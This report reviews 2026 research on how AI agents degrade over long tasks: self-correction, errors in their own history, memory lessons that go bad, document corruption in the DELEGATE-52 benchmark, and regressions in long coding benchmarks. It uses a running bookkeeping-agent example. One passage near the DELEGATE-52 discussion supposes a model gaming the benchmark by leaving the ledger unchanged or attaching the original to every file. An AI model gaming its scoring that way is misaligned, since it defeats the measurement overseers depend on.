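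Reviews are safer when the model can check its answer. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five newer models a logic problem that required setting variables to true or false so that a formula held. A solution is hard to find but easy to check. Reviewing raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 76% to 94% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%, and no model changed more than 2.1% of all its answers from right to wrong. On hard reasoning and knowledge questions, that share reached 13%. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained only about one point on an expert-level exam, because it corrected 10.6% of its answers but made 9.3% wrong that had been right.

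The bookkeeping agent can likewise check that a list of payments adds up to the recorded total, but it cannot find out from its own notes whether the bank paid Halden.

Models trained to reason before answering may already check their work along the way, leaving less for a separate review to find. In Zhang's tests, Phi-4-reasoning-plus corrected 27 of 1,319 mathematics answers and made 31 correct ones wrong, although many of its attempts hit a limit on reasoning length. Small changes are common in other tests too. In *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (2026), Qwen3-8B answered 783 of 1,000 mathematics questions correctly at first and 788 after reviewing its own answers.

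Models can also be worse at spotting their own errors than errors from elsewhere. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites an experiment by Tsui with 14 open models that had no such training. On average, they failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they corrected when the same errors came from outside. *Cross-Context Review* therefore proposes reviewing output in a fresh session.

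Correcting only some errors may achieve little. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 agent runs that contained errors. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of the runs where they recovered from every error, 18.0% of those where they recovered from only some, and 20.6% of those where they recovered from none. Task difficulty probably explains part of the difference, since agents are more likely both to recover from errors and to finish when the task is easy.

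### Errors in the model's own history

When an agent overlooks a mistake, the mistake stays in its context. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this makes new mistakes more likely. The researchers gave models a list of common words, each paired with a number, and then named one word per turn. The model had to look up the number, add it to a running total and report the new total without writing out its reasoning. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers in the transcript with artificial ones, making a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100 so that the history was always the same length.

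The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. With an error-free history, very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were still nearly perfect after 100 turns, while smaller ones had become less accurate. But errors in the history made the large models less accurate too. This may be because models are trained to predict the most likely continuation of a text, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them.

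When the Qwen3 models reasoned before answering, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect of earlier errors. The Qwen3 models had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards success at a task and may make them less likely to continue a pattern. The transcript also left out their reasoning from earlier turns. The experiment does not show which of these made the difference.

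Telling models to recheck the total at every turn was less effective. Gemma 3 models improved at first, but the checks filled their context windows sooner, and accuracy then fell sharply. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking. Showing Gemma 3 12B only the most recent turns helped considerably, but this works only if those turns contain everything the model needs.

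The researchers scored each update separately, so a model that correctly adds 12 to a wrong total gets full marks for that turn, even though the new total is also wrong. Resistance to self-conditioning therefore helps an agent avoid some new mistakes, but it does not correct a total that is already wrong.

### When a clean history hides an error

Deleting mistakes from an agent's history, as these results might suggest doing, can backfire if the mistake has already changed something outside the context window. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by interrupting agents after they had saved a wrong value, such as the wrong venue in a weekly plan. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then took over from 319 such points with different versions of the history, but the plan itself contained the error every time.

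| History given to the new agent | Correct entries among the next few due |
|---|---|
| Original history, including the error | 50% |
| The same, plus a note with no useful content | 51% |
| The same, plus a note naming the error and giving the right value | 66% |
| The error replaced by a record of the agent entering the right value | 44% |

Both of the last two versions contain the right value, so seeing it was not enough. The new agent had less reason to reopen the entry when the history showed it as already correct. This explains only part of the loss, because more of the loss was in other entries.

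The successful note contained the answer, which a real agent rarely has. In a separate experiment, a note that identified the error without giving the right value had no clear effect. The successful note also came as a user message, which may influence models more than their own past actions do.

Pakhomov and colleagues also varied whether a change to a database had taken effect and whether the history reported it as a success or a failure. When the change had not taken effect, a false report of success lowered the share of completed tasks from 45% to 28%. When the change had taken effect, a false report of failure lowered the share from 49% to 38%. In tasks where the change added a record, Claude Sonnet 5 added the record again in 51% of runs after a false report of failure, compared with 4% after a true report of success. A bookkeeping agent that made this error could pay Halden twice.

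### One pass against repeated rewriting

Consolidation also replaces a record of events with a shorter, cleaner account. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when an agent does this repeatedly. The main experiments use ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids.

They took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory and gave it the correct solutions to turn into lessons, so it had no bad experience to learn from. When GPT-5.4 consolidated all the solutions in one pass, it still solved every puzzle, even after 50 rounds. When it updated the lessons after each puzzle, it solved only about half by the tenth round. (The abstract gives 54% as the share it failed, but in the main text this is roughly the share it still solved.)

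The team then ran the experiment ten times on a larger set of 33 puzzles. An epoch is one pass through the set.

| Memory | Average accuracy | Puzzles solved in at least one of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 |
| Lessons after 1 epoch | 55.1% | 22 |
| Lessons after 10 epochs | 38.5% | 20 |

Zhang and colleagues chose these puzzles because GPT-5.4 could solve them without memory, which favours the top row. This choice cannot explain the fall from 55.1% to 38.5%, because the agent used lessons in both cases.

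The average barely changed in the first epoch, but the agent could no longer solve 11 of the 33 puzzles in any of the ten runs. It solved the other 22 about 83% of the time, which kept the average steady and hid the loss.

The researchers also let agents inspect, revise and delete their memories as they saw fit over 400 steps.

| Model | No memory | Peak | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
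| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models improved and then declined. Some decline after a peak is expected, because the peak is the best of several noisy scores. Comparing the final scores with no-memory scores avoids this problem and gives a more mixed result. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek ended 10 points below their no-memory scores, GLM ended level, and Claude was still 8 points ahead.

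The team gave models the raw records of earlier tasks to test whether the experience or the rewriting was at fault. On simulated household tasks, GPT-5.4 mini succeeded 54% of the time without memory, 90% with all the raw records, and between 58% and 85% with four versions of consolidated lessons. Raw records beat all four versions in five of the seven comparisons across two benchmarks, so they contained useful information that the lessons had often lost. However, all these records fitted into the prompt, and the records from months of work would not.

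A crowded context window does not explain the decline either. Padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by less than four points.

### How lessons go bad

Zhang and colleagues identify three causes. One is that models group experiences that don't belong together. When an agent managed its own records, it needed 568 examples before its store covered all six puzzle types in the test. An agent forced to write lessons after every eight examples often merged different types.

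Models also drop the conditions under which a lesson applies. For example, the bookkeeping agent's 45-day rule for timber suppliers might have been true only of large orders. The team compared a memory built up across 15 science tasks with memories made separately for each task. According to a language model that labelled the lessons, the shared memory gained overgeneral ones at about five times the rate of the separate memories.

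The third cause is that the examples are too narrow. After a long run of similar puzzles, agents still solved exact repeats but failed on simple variations. Similarly, a rule meant to cover all timber suppliers might describe only the one the firm pays most often.

In a simulated web shop, a single bad lesson led the agent to keep clicking "Next" instead of "Buy Now". The agent succeeded more often after the researchers deleted the lesson.

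To find out which part of the updating process caused the damage, the team restricted the actions and information available to GPT-5.4 when it wrote new lessons.

| Method of updating | Accuracy at step 400 |
|---|---|
| Rewrites old lessons | 43.2% |
| Only adds lessons, with old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Adds and deletes lessons, but never rewrites them | 64.0% |
| Only adds lessons, with old ones hidden | 70.0% |
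| Keeps raw records and writes no lessons | 76.6% |

The paper describes rewriting as the most damaging step, but banning it gained only 6.8 points. Also hiding the old lessons gained another 20, so more of the damage seems to have come from old lessons influencing new ones. This would also help explain why one pass worked better than many, since in a single pass a mistaken early lesson is not yet there to distort later ones.

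### From a rule to actions and back

A deleted lesson can still influence a new one. Suppose the bookkeeping agent adopts its 45-day rule and applies it to Halden, whose terms are 30 days. The ledger then shows a series of payments made at 45 days. The owner deletes the rule, but the agent later reviews the ledger, sees a consistent pattern and writes the rule again.

In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) use the term "error reproduction" for a cycle in which a faulty rule leads to faulty actions, the agent records those actions, and it then derives a new faulty rule from the record.

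They looked for signs of this in agents that stored lessons. They flagged a lesson if the agents' success rate was at least 5 percentage points lower on tasks where they had retrieved it than on other tasks. For each new lesson, they then traced which older lessons had been in the agent's context when it produced the records that the new lesson was based on. In most of the six settings, new lessons were flagged more often if at least one of these older lessons was also flagged. The largest gap was 55 percentage points.

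This is only an association, as Wang and colleagues stress. Agents will fail more often when they retrieve a lesson about a hard kind of task, even if the lesson is sound. Lessons derived from those attempts will probably concern the same hard tasks, so they would also tend to be flagged. The paper also lacks the group sizes needed to judge how reliable the gaps are. A stronger test would be to plant a false rule, let the agent act on it, delete the rule and see whether the agent writes it again. The researchers did supply false rules in one small experiment, but they measured only the immediate effect. Qwen3-Coder-Next completed 23% of 30 tasks without rules, 40% with useful ones and 20% with false ones.

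### Lessons that last for one task

Wang and colleagues propose that agents keep records of past tasks but discard the lessons they draw from them. For each new task, the agent retrieves records of similar tasks, including whether each attempt succeeded. It can use these records directly or turn them into a lesson, such as a pattern to imitate, a plan, or a warning against past mistakes. It chooses among these options based on what has worked before. After the task, it deletes any lesson it wrote and saves a record of the new attempt.

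The team compared this design with other kinds of memory on three benchmarks, using three models. The table shows average success on new tasks after ten rounds of practice.

| What the agent keeps | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Lessons | 49.0% |
| Records and lessons | 49.3% |
| Comments on failures (Reflexion) | 52.9% |
| Records | 53.5% |
| Records, with temporary lessons | 59.9% |

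In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, the seven methods with memory beat the agent without it in 58 of 63 comparisons, so the title does not describe the results well. It does fit a narrower result, that adding lasting lessons to the records lowered success in seven of the nine settings. The lessons may have done harm partly by displacing records, since both had to share limited space in the context.

A direct comparison supports discarding lessons. Llama 4 Scout succeeded on 54.7% of household tasks when it discarded its lessons and on 26.7% when it kept them, which was slightly worse than having no memory. For the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next, the figures were 96.0% and 92.7%. In another experiment, GPT-5.5 screened new lessons before Qwen stored them. This raised success on shopping tasks from 38.7% to 46.0% for an agent that kept only lessons. But adding the screened lessons to the design with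 temporary lessons lowered success from 56.0% to 44.0%.

Discarding the lesson does not break the loop completely, because the record still contains the actions the lesson led to. In these benchmarks, the record also shows whether the attempt succeeded, whereas the bookkeeping agent is not told whether it succeeded when it files a report.

### Feedback from outside the memory

An agent with no outside check on its notes might compare each new note with those it already has. If an error has already spread through the notes, this can entrench it. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated agents that answered questions from a store of records and added their answers to it. The store usually ended up either mostly true or mostly false. When most records were initially false, a filter that admitted only consistent answers made the store almost entirely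 false.

Models were also more likely to copy a false record if they knew little about the subject. When every record in the store was false, they repeated the falsehood 71% of the time for the facts they knew least well and 41% for those they knew best. They may therefore be especially likely to copy false records about things they can't have learned in training, such as whether a small firm has paid its timber bill. The exact rates may not carry over to real agents, because the simulation retrieved records at random, and retrieving them by similarity changed the share of runs that ended mostly false by 50 percentage points.

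A fixed number of outside checks helped more early in the simulation than late in it. The bookkeeping agent would therefore do best to check the bank statement before it first writes "paid", because later notes and reports will not yet have copied the claim.

The case for keeping the original evidence is stronger than the case for selective rewriting. When Zhang and colleagues let agents choose whether to keep, delete or consolidate records, the agents kept most of them and consolidated few. These agents were about twice as accurate as agents forced to consolidate at every step, but agents that could not consolidate at all did at least as well as those given the choice. Over a year of bookkeeping, the records will outgrow the context window, so the agent will need summaries. It can still keep the invoices and the bank's replies, and consult these instead of its last summary when it revises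 a rule about timber suppliers.

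## Experiments on documents edited many times over

A firm can keep its invoices and bank replies intact because nobody needs to change them. But the bookkeeping agent has to edit the ledger week after week, and each edit can damage entries that should have stayed the same. DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that Microsoft Research published in April 2026, measures this kind of damage.

### Splitting a ledger and merging it back

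One of the benchmark's documents is an accounting ledger. A model splits the ledger into separate files, one for each category of expense. In a new session, it merges those files back into one ledger. If both edits are correct, the merged ledger has the same content as the original, so the researchers can score the result without asking an accountant to prepare a correct set of split files.

Let *s* be the original document, *M* the model, and $x^{\rightarrow}$ and $x^{\leftarrow}$ the instructions for an edit and its reversal. One round trip is then

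$$t = M(s;\,x^{\rightarrow}), \qquad \hat{s} = M(t;\,x^{\leftarrow}),$$

and the score is the similarity of $\hat{s}$ to *s*. The next round trip uses a different reversible edit and starts from $\hat{s}$, including any errors in it. A full run has ten round trips, or 20 edits, and every score compares the latest version with the original. The model has no memory of its earlier sessions, so its past mistakes can affect it only through the document.

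The benchmark covers 52 domains, including recipes, chess games, textile patterns and crystallography. It has 310 work environments, each with real documents of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens in total and usually five to ten reversible edits. The model's input also includes 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of "distractors", related documents that the edits don't require. If an edit would lose information, such as the order of the entries, the model has to record that information so it can reverse the edit later.

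For each domain, the team wrote a program that breaks a document into its parts, such as a recipe's ingredients and steps, and compares their content. Harmless differences in spacing or quotation marks don't count. If a fifth of the parts are missing, the score is at most 80%.

A model that returned every document unchanged would earn a perfect score. To check for this, GPT-5.4 classified 12,409 edits. Models had carried out 94% of them at least in part, so low scores mostly reflect failed attempts. But 17% of the edits were only partly done, which makes them easier to reverse, so the scores may be somewhat too high.

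### Scores after 20 edits

The researchers tested 19 models. The three best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, lost an average of 25% of the content by the end of a run. Gemini had the highest final score, at 80.9%.

Python code was the only domain in which most models preserved nearly everything. The average loss there was below 1%, according to Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a May 2026 reply to the debate about the paper. In single round trips with GPT-5.2, repetitive, tightly structured documents scored higher than ordinary prose.

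| Model | Version from | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 88.9% | 62.2% | 49.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 90.8% | 69.9% | 60.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 92.7% | 74.4% | 66.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |

The models' scores were within six points of each other after two edits but 22 points apart after 20, so early scores may be a poor basis for forecasting later ones.

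The team also extended some runs to 100 edits by repeating the same tasks. In these runs, GPT-5.4's score kept falling, though at a slowing rate, from 72.9% after 20 edits to 66.2% after 50 and 58.7% after 100.

The scores fall more slowly than they would if the errors compounded, which is how the paper describes them. If every round trip preserved 94.3% of what was left, GPT-5.4 would finish the normal run at 56%, not 71.5%. Earlier errors do sometimes cause new ones. In 8% of the edits from the worst-scoring round trips, the model could no longer follow the instruction because an earlier mistake had damaged the material it referred to. But most of the decline looks like new damage added to the old. In the terms of the model above, the experiment shows a high *a* and gives little evidence of a high *b*.

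Repetition is probably one reason for the slowdown. In a separate experiment, models repeated a single edit and its reversal ten times instead of alternating between several edits. GPT-5.4 finished at 87.1% with one repeated edit and 66.9% with a variety of edits, and three older models showed similar gaps. A document that has been through an edit once has already lost whatever that edit tends to destroy. Real jobs keep requiring new kinds of edits, so 100 different edits might do more damage than the extended runs suggest.

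### A few large failures

The average scores fall smoothly, but within individual runs, models reproduced the document almost perfectly in some round trips and lost 10 to 30 points or more in a few others. The researchers call a loss of at least 10 points in one round trip a critical failure. These failures account for 81% of all points lost by GPT-5.4 and a larger share for every other model.

| Model | Runs with a critical failure | Average points lost in critical failures | Average points lost in smaller drops |
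|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38% | 19.2 | 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 26.6 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 26.4 | 6.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 49.8 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 89.6 | 4.1 |

Smaller drops cost each of the 19 models between about 3 and 8 points per run, so nearly all of the difference between strong and weak models comes from critical failures. Stronger models have fewer of them, and have them later. (Weak models also have less content left to lose in small amounts, which flatters them in the last column.)

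A critical failure may include more than one mistake, since the score is taken after two edits, and a model that misreads one column of a ledger can get a hundred entries wrong in a single pass. The finding does rule out steady degradation at every step.

For the owner of the furniture firm, several good weeks are therefore weak evidence about the next one. The ledger may survive a dozen edits undamaged and then lose a tenth of its content when the agent reorganises it for the tax year. If the owner inspected only a few recent edits, they would probably miss the damaging one. But a sudden large loss is easier to detect automatically than a slow one, if a program compares the ledger before and after each edit.

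The risk of a first critical failure also fell over the course of a run. For GPT-5.4, it was 13.9% in the first round trip. If it had stayed at that level, 78% of the model's runs would have had a critical failure by the end, but only 55% did. This is probably because the runs that hadn't yet failed were the easier cases, as with METR's tasks, and because the edits were repeated. The model can't have become more careful, since each session started afresh.

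### Missing entries and altered entries

A model can damage a document by deleting entries or by getting them wrong. To separate the two, the researchers counted the entries in 38 domains where counting makes sense. Suppose a ledger starts with 100 entries, ends with 90 and scores 70%. The ten missing entries account for 10 of the 30 lost points, and the other 20 count as corruption.

By this measure, deletion caused 70% to 73% of the loss for two weak models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The division is approximate because a model that drops one payment and enters another twice leaves the number of entries unchanged, so the whole loss counts as corruption. In a second analysis, which sorted individual failures by type, the difference between models was smaller. Deletion made up 28% of failures for Claude Opus 4.6 and 43% for GPT-4o.

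Newer models have reduced deletion much more than corruption. GPT-4o lost 85 points in total, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost about 27. If corruption's share of the loss in the 38 domains holds for the whole benchmark, corruption accounts for about 25 of GPT-4o's lost points and about 20 of Claude's.

This makes the remaining errors harder to notice. A ledger missing a third of its entries looks too short, but one with the right number of entries looks normal even if some are under the wrong supplier or have the wrong date. Checking that the total is unchanged would catch altered amounts, but not a payment to Halden Timber that has moved to another supplier's account.

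Asking a model to compare the two versions may not help much either. When the team tested GPT-5.4 as a judge of document similarity, its ratings explained only about 22% of the variation in the benchmark's scores for documents of similar length. Such judges tended to give high ratings to damaged documents that looked like the original. These were overall ratings, though, and a model told to check each entry against the original might do better.

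### Longer documents and irrelevant files

To measure the effect of length, the team took documents of about 10,000 tokens from five domains and cut them to smaller sizes. GPT-5.4 then made the same edits at every size, with no distractors.

| Document size | After 2 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 97.3% | 91.4% |
| 4,000 tokens | 94.1% | 79.0% |
| 10,000 tokens | 90.1% | 59.9% |

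Longer documents lost a much larger share of their content, so the risk to each entry each time the model copied it must have grown with the size of the document. If the risk had been the same at every length, longer documents would have contained more errors but lost the same share. Yet 10,000 tokens is a small fraction of a modern context window. A model may be able to find any entry in a text of that length and still be unable to rewrite the text without damaging it.

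The researchers say that the effects of length and repeated editing multiply, and the figures are roughly consistent with this. The longest documents lost 3.7 times as much as the shortest after two edits and 4.7 times as much after 20. But the experiment used only one model and five documents of each size, so one or two critical failures could noticeably shift these averages.

Distractors had little effect at first but did more harm as edits accumulated. Removing them raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.4 points after two edits and by 6.3 points after 20. For GPT-5.2, the gains were 0.7 and 8.4 points. A firm that tests its agent on only a couple of edits might therefore miss the harm caused by leaving old drafts and unrelated files in the working folder.

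### Rewriting the whole file

In the main experiment, models had no tools. They read all the files and wrote out complete new versions, even when most of the text was supposed to stay the same. Simon Willison, a software developer, objected to this setup in the Hacker News thread *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*. He wrote that experienced users already know not to pass long texts through a model this way, and that modern coding agents have commands that replace or insert a single passage without changing the rest of the file.

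The researchers also tested four models in a simple harness that let the models read, write and delete files and run Python code. All four did worse with these tools than without them.

| Model | Final score without tools | Final score with tools | Edits made only by running code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5% | 40.4% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.5% | 52.1% | 15% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.1% | 63.4% | 39% |
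| GPT-5.4 | 71.5% | 68.3% | 45% |

Willison replied that reading a file and then writing it is "just round-tripping with an extra step". The last column supports him to some extent, because having tools hurt performance most for the models that still wrote most files out by hand. He concluded that the results reflect the harness design more than the models, and that an experienced engineer could get better results. His conclusion is plausible, but nobody in the thread ran the benchmark with a better harness.

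A better harness would help with some edits more than others. With a command that replaces a single passage, an agent can correct one date in a ledger without changing any other entry. That command is of little use for splitting the ledger by category, because every entry has to move. A script could move the entries without retyping them, but the model would still have to decide which category each one belongs to. Many of the benchmark's edits reorganise a whole document like this, but in ordinary bookkeeping such edits are less common than adding an invoice.

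Targeted edits also have the advantage of requiring less output when documents are long. *LEDGER* (2026), which tests a method for such edits, points out that the output needed to regenerate a document grows in proportion to its length. Correcting one date in a 100,000-token document by regenerating it would mean writing 100,000 tokens.

### When agents edit only part of a document

Other benchmarks from 2026 show that agents can also do damage without rewriting everything. They test more ordinary kinds of editing than DELEGATE-52 does, though none repeats its experiment.

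*DocOps* (2026) had agents work on spreadsheets, slides and text documents in their native formats. The agents' edits often looked right where they were made but broke something else, such as a formula, a validation rule or a hidden sheet. The most common failure was accepting a result that looked right without checking that it met the requirements. Suppose the bookkeeping agent replaces the formula for the month's total with its current result. The sheet looks the same, but the total won't include the next invoice.

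Editing a file with code can corrupt it or lose the edits. A Word document is a compressed package of smaller files, and some agents in *WordInferBench* (2026) unpacked it, changed the text inside and repacked it. The software they used could rename labels in one place while other parts still referred to the old names. Word then failed to open the document or silently dropped the changes. These cases come from an inspection of failed attempts, so they don't show how often this happens.

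An agent can also change too little. *EditPropBench* (2026) changes one fact in a scientific manuscript and measures whether a model also updates the statements that depend on it. When the dependence was only implicit, the five systems that edited the text directly updated between 15% and 71% of these statements. Targeted editing does not prevent this kind of error. If Halden shortens its payment terms to 14 days, an agent can correct the line that states them but leave a sentence in the Friday report saying that all timber suppliers give the firm a month to pay. Such an error would barely affect a DELEGATE-52 score, because the benchmark measures whether content survives, not whether it is still true.

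### Round trips and ordinary work

People seldom ask for an edit and then its exact reversal. The benchmark uses this round trip to score edits without an answer key, which limits it to edits that can be reversed. That excludes much of a bookkeeper's work, such as deleting a duplicate entry or rewriting an explanation for the owner. A commenter on Hacker News guessed that most errors happen in the reversal, which would make the results less worrying for work that only goes forward. The benchmark can't test this guess because its score doesn't separate errors in the original edit from errors in the reversal.

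The model also cannot look at the original or at earlier versions during a run, and no user reports a missing payment, so the repair rate *r* is close to zero by design. It isn't exactly zero, because scores occasionally rise. GPT-5.4's drops add up to 32.7 points per run, but it ends only 28.5 points below a perfect score, so it regained about 4 points. A later edit might fix a formatting error that had made part of a file unreadable, but it can't recover a payment that has vanished from every file.

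In a real firm, the owner could restore the ledger from last week's copy if somebody noticed the loss in time. Several commenters said that they compare each new version with the previous one and approve only the differences. This works well for a corrected date, but after a reorganisation nearly every line appears as a change, so the approval is much less useful when a critical failure is most likely to matter.

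In its reply, Microsoft Research accepted many of these limits. It called DELEGATE-52 a stress test and diagnostic tool, not a measure of overall capability or of users' results, and said the test harness was not representative of production systems. It said such systems can reduce the losses through repeated checks and specialised tools, but gave no figures for how much. The benchmark is best read as an estimate of the damage models do when they rewrite documents unsupervised. It overstates the damage a careful firm would see, but perhaps not the damage when an owner hands over the files and reads only a weekly report.

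### How quickly models are improving

The scores of OpenAI's models rose from 14.7% for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT-5.4 sixteen months later. More than half of that gain came in the first five months, when GPT-4.1 reached 49.5%. The remaining loss is a better guide to progress, since scores cannot exceed 100%. It fell by 41% between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and by another 44% in the eleven months to GPT-5.4. If it kept falling at the second, slower rate, it would be about 18% in December 2026.

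That is only a rough projection from three models, and GPT-6 Astra and other newer models may do much better. Developers could also train models on this task, as the paper suggests, because the scoring is automatic. They would have to reward models for carrying out each edit as well as for restoring the document. Otherwise a model could learn to leave the ledger unchanged, or to attach a copy of the original to every file it writes.

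## Long simulations of codebases and businesses

An agent can harm its later work without making an error in the ordinary sense. It might organise the furniture firm's ledger by supplier, which works well until the owner asks for costs by product and the agent has to rearrange every entry. To study such effects, researchers have agents maintain a program or run a simulated business over many steps, with each step building on the agent's earlier work.

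### How working code makes later changes harder

Programmers check code with tests, which run the code and compare the result with the expected one. Suppose an agent maintains the program that prints a firm's invoices, and every test passes. The agent may still have copied the tax calculation into three places, so it has to find all three when the tax rate changes. The code that prints an invoice may also update the stock list, so a change to the layout can disturb the stock figures. Or the program may assume that all customers pay in euros, although nobody wrote this down, and the first Swiss customer gets a wrong bill.

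Technical debt is the future work that such shortcuts create. A regression occurs when a change breaks something that used to work. A test can reveal a regression only if it covers the broken part and somebody runs it.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that searches Python code. Later requests add JavaScript and C++, then Go, Rust and Java. An agent that wrote Python's rules into every part of its first version has to rewrite much of the program each time, while an agent that kept those rules separate does not. Tests of the first version would not distinguish between the two programs.

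### The same changes on clean and on inherited code

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark originally named EvoClaw, replayed the development of seven open-source projects. It divided their histories into 98 milestones, with 9 to 23 per project. Each milestone is a coherent piece of new functionality, and the human developers changed an average of 27 files to implement one. An agent received a written description of each milestone after finishing the earlier ones that milestone depended on.

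In the continuous condition, agents worked through the whole series of milestones in one copy of the project. In the independent condition, they started each milestone from a clean copy containing the human developers' work up to that point. Both used the same milestones, so the difficulty of later tasks cannot explain a difference between the conditions.

The score combines two measures. Recall, *R*, is the share of the tests for the new functionality that the agent's code passes. Precision, *P*, compares these newly passing tests with older tests that the agent broke:

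$$P = \frac{\text{fixed} + 1}{\text{fixed} + \text{broken} + 1}, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Leading models scored over 80% on clean copies, but no agent scored above 38% in the continuous condition. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. No agent passed every test on more than 13% of milestones, and most of the fully passed milestones came early in a series.

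The formula makes the drop look worse than it might seem to a user. An average milestone has 17 tests of new functionality and 6,218 older tests. If an agent passes all 17 new tests but breaks 17 of the older ones, it has broken only 0.3% of the older tests, yet its precision falls to 51% and its score to 68%. A score of 38% therefore doesn't mean that 62% of the software has stopped working, but the gap between the two conditions is real because the same formula applies to both.

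Recall grew almost linearly over a series, which means that agents kept adding new functionality at a fairly steady rate. Precision levelled off because they could not stop regressions from building up. To see how regressions accumulated, Deng and colleagues followed each test that began to fail under Claude Opus 4.6 until it passed again or the run ended. Later in the series, a growing share of the failures came from earlier milestones, or from tests that could not run because earlier code was faulty. A second model classified the causes and attributed about 57% of the events in these chains of failures to faulty logic in code that was aimed at the right goal.

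The paper calls this a "snowball effect". In the model above, a snowball effect requires errors that cause more errors (a high *b*), but errors can also pile up just because few get repaired (a low *r*). Code that prevents later tests from running is some evidence of a high *b*, and better evidence than the document experiments provided. But if the damage were spreading quickly, new functionality should also have become harder to add, and the nearly linear recall suggests that this happened only to a limited extent.

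### Programs that agents build from nothing

Agents in SWE-Milestone inherit a well-organised project from human developers, while those in SlopCodeBench write the first version themselves and then extend it. SlopCodeBench has 36 problems with three to eight steps each, 196 steps in total. Each step starts a new session with the latest request and the existing files, but without the earlier conversation. The agent never sees the tests that score its work.

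The table shows how often five of the 15 models passed different sets of tests.

| Model | All tests, old and new | All tests for the new step | Main tests for the new step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 26.0% | 60.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.7% | 18.9% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 20.9% | 67.3% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 2.0% | 4.1% | 28.1% |

No model got through a whole problem without failing a test. GPT-5.5 passed all the new tests on 55 steps, but on 26 of those it failed an older test. Some of these failures are regressions, while others may come from a requirement that the agent missed at the first step and never went back to.

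In SlopCodeBench, the models' average success on the main tests fell from 64.6% at the first step to 35.5% at the last. These tests cover only the new request, so old failures don't directly count against the agent. But the later requests may simply be harder, and the benchmark has no clean version of the code to try them on.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured the code itself. Their measure of "erosion" shows how much of a program's complexity sits in a few overgrown functions (named blocks of code that each do one job). It uses a standard count, CC, of the independent paths through a function, which grows with every yes-or-no decision in it. Each function *f* gets a weight,

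$$m(f) = \mathrm{CC}(f)\times\sqrt{\text{lines of code in } f},$$

and erosion is the share of the total weight in functions whose CC is above 10. "Verbosity" is the share of lines that are duplicates or match known wasteful patterns.

Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one program written by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight steps. It handled seven options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches, though a shared helper would have been enough.

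Human programmers' code also deteriorates, but less. Average erosion was 0.34 across 473 public Python projects, compared with 0.68 for the agents, and it rose over time in 53% of the projects. Orlanski and colleagues estimate that erosion grew five times as fast in the agents' code. That estimate is less reliable because it compares growth over a whole new feature in a young program with growth between sampled changes in a project that may be many years old.

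Messy code may also matter less for these scores than one would expect. When the team told GPT-5.5 to avoid a list of bad habits, erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of steps that passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. If erosion were a main cause of the failures, cleaner code should have helped. Perhaps three to eight steps are too few for clean code to help, or the instruction distracted the model from the task. The experiment shows that agents' code gets messier, but not that the mess made them fail. The instruction also reduced the initial mess more than its growth. Only GPT-5.4 ended a typical problem with cleaner code than it started with.

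### Months of project history

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) covered longer stretches of real development. Each of its 100 tasks starts from an old version of a Python project and aims for a version that is, on average, 233 days and 71 recorded changes later. One agent reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements. A second agent changes the code, the system runs the tests again, and the cycle repeats for up to 20 rounds. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026) used a published release with 226 tasks.

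Most of the 20 models in the original experiment got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without causing a regression. Only two Claude Opus models did so in more than half. The rules probably made this harder, because neither agent could run tests. They learned of a regression only after the round ended, whereas a programmer would normally run the tests before submitting a change.

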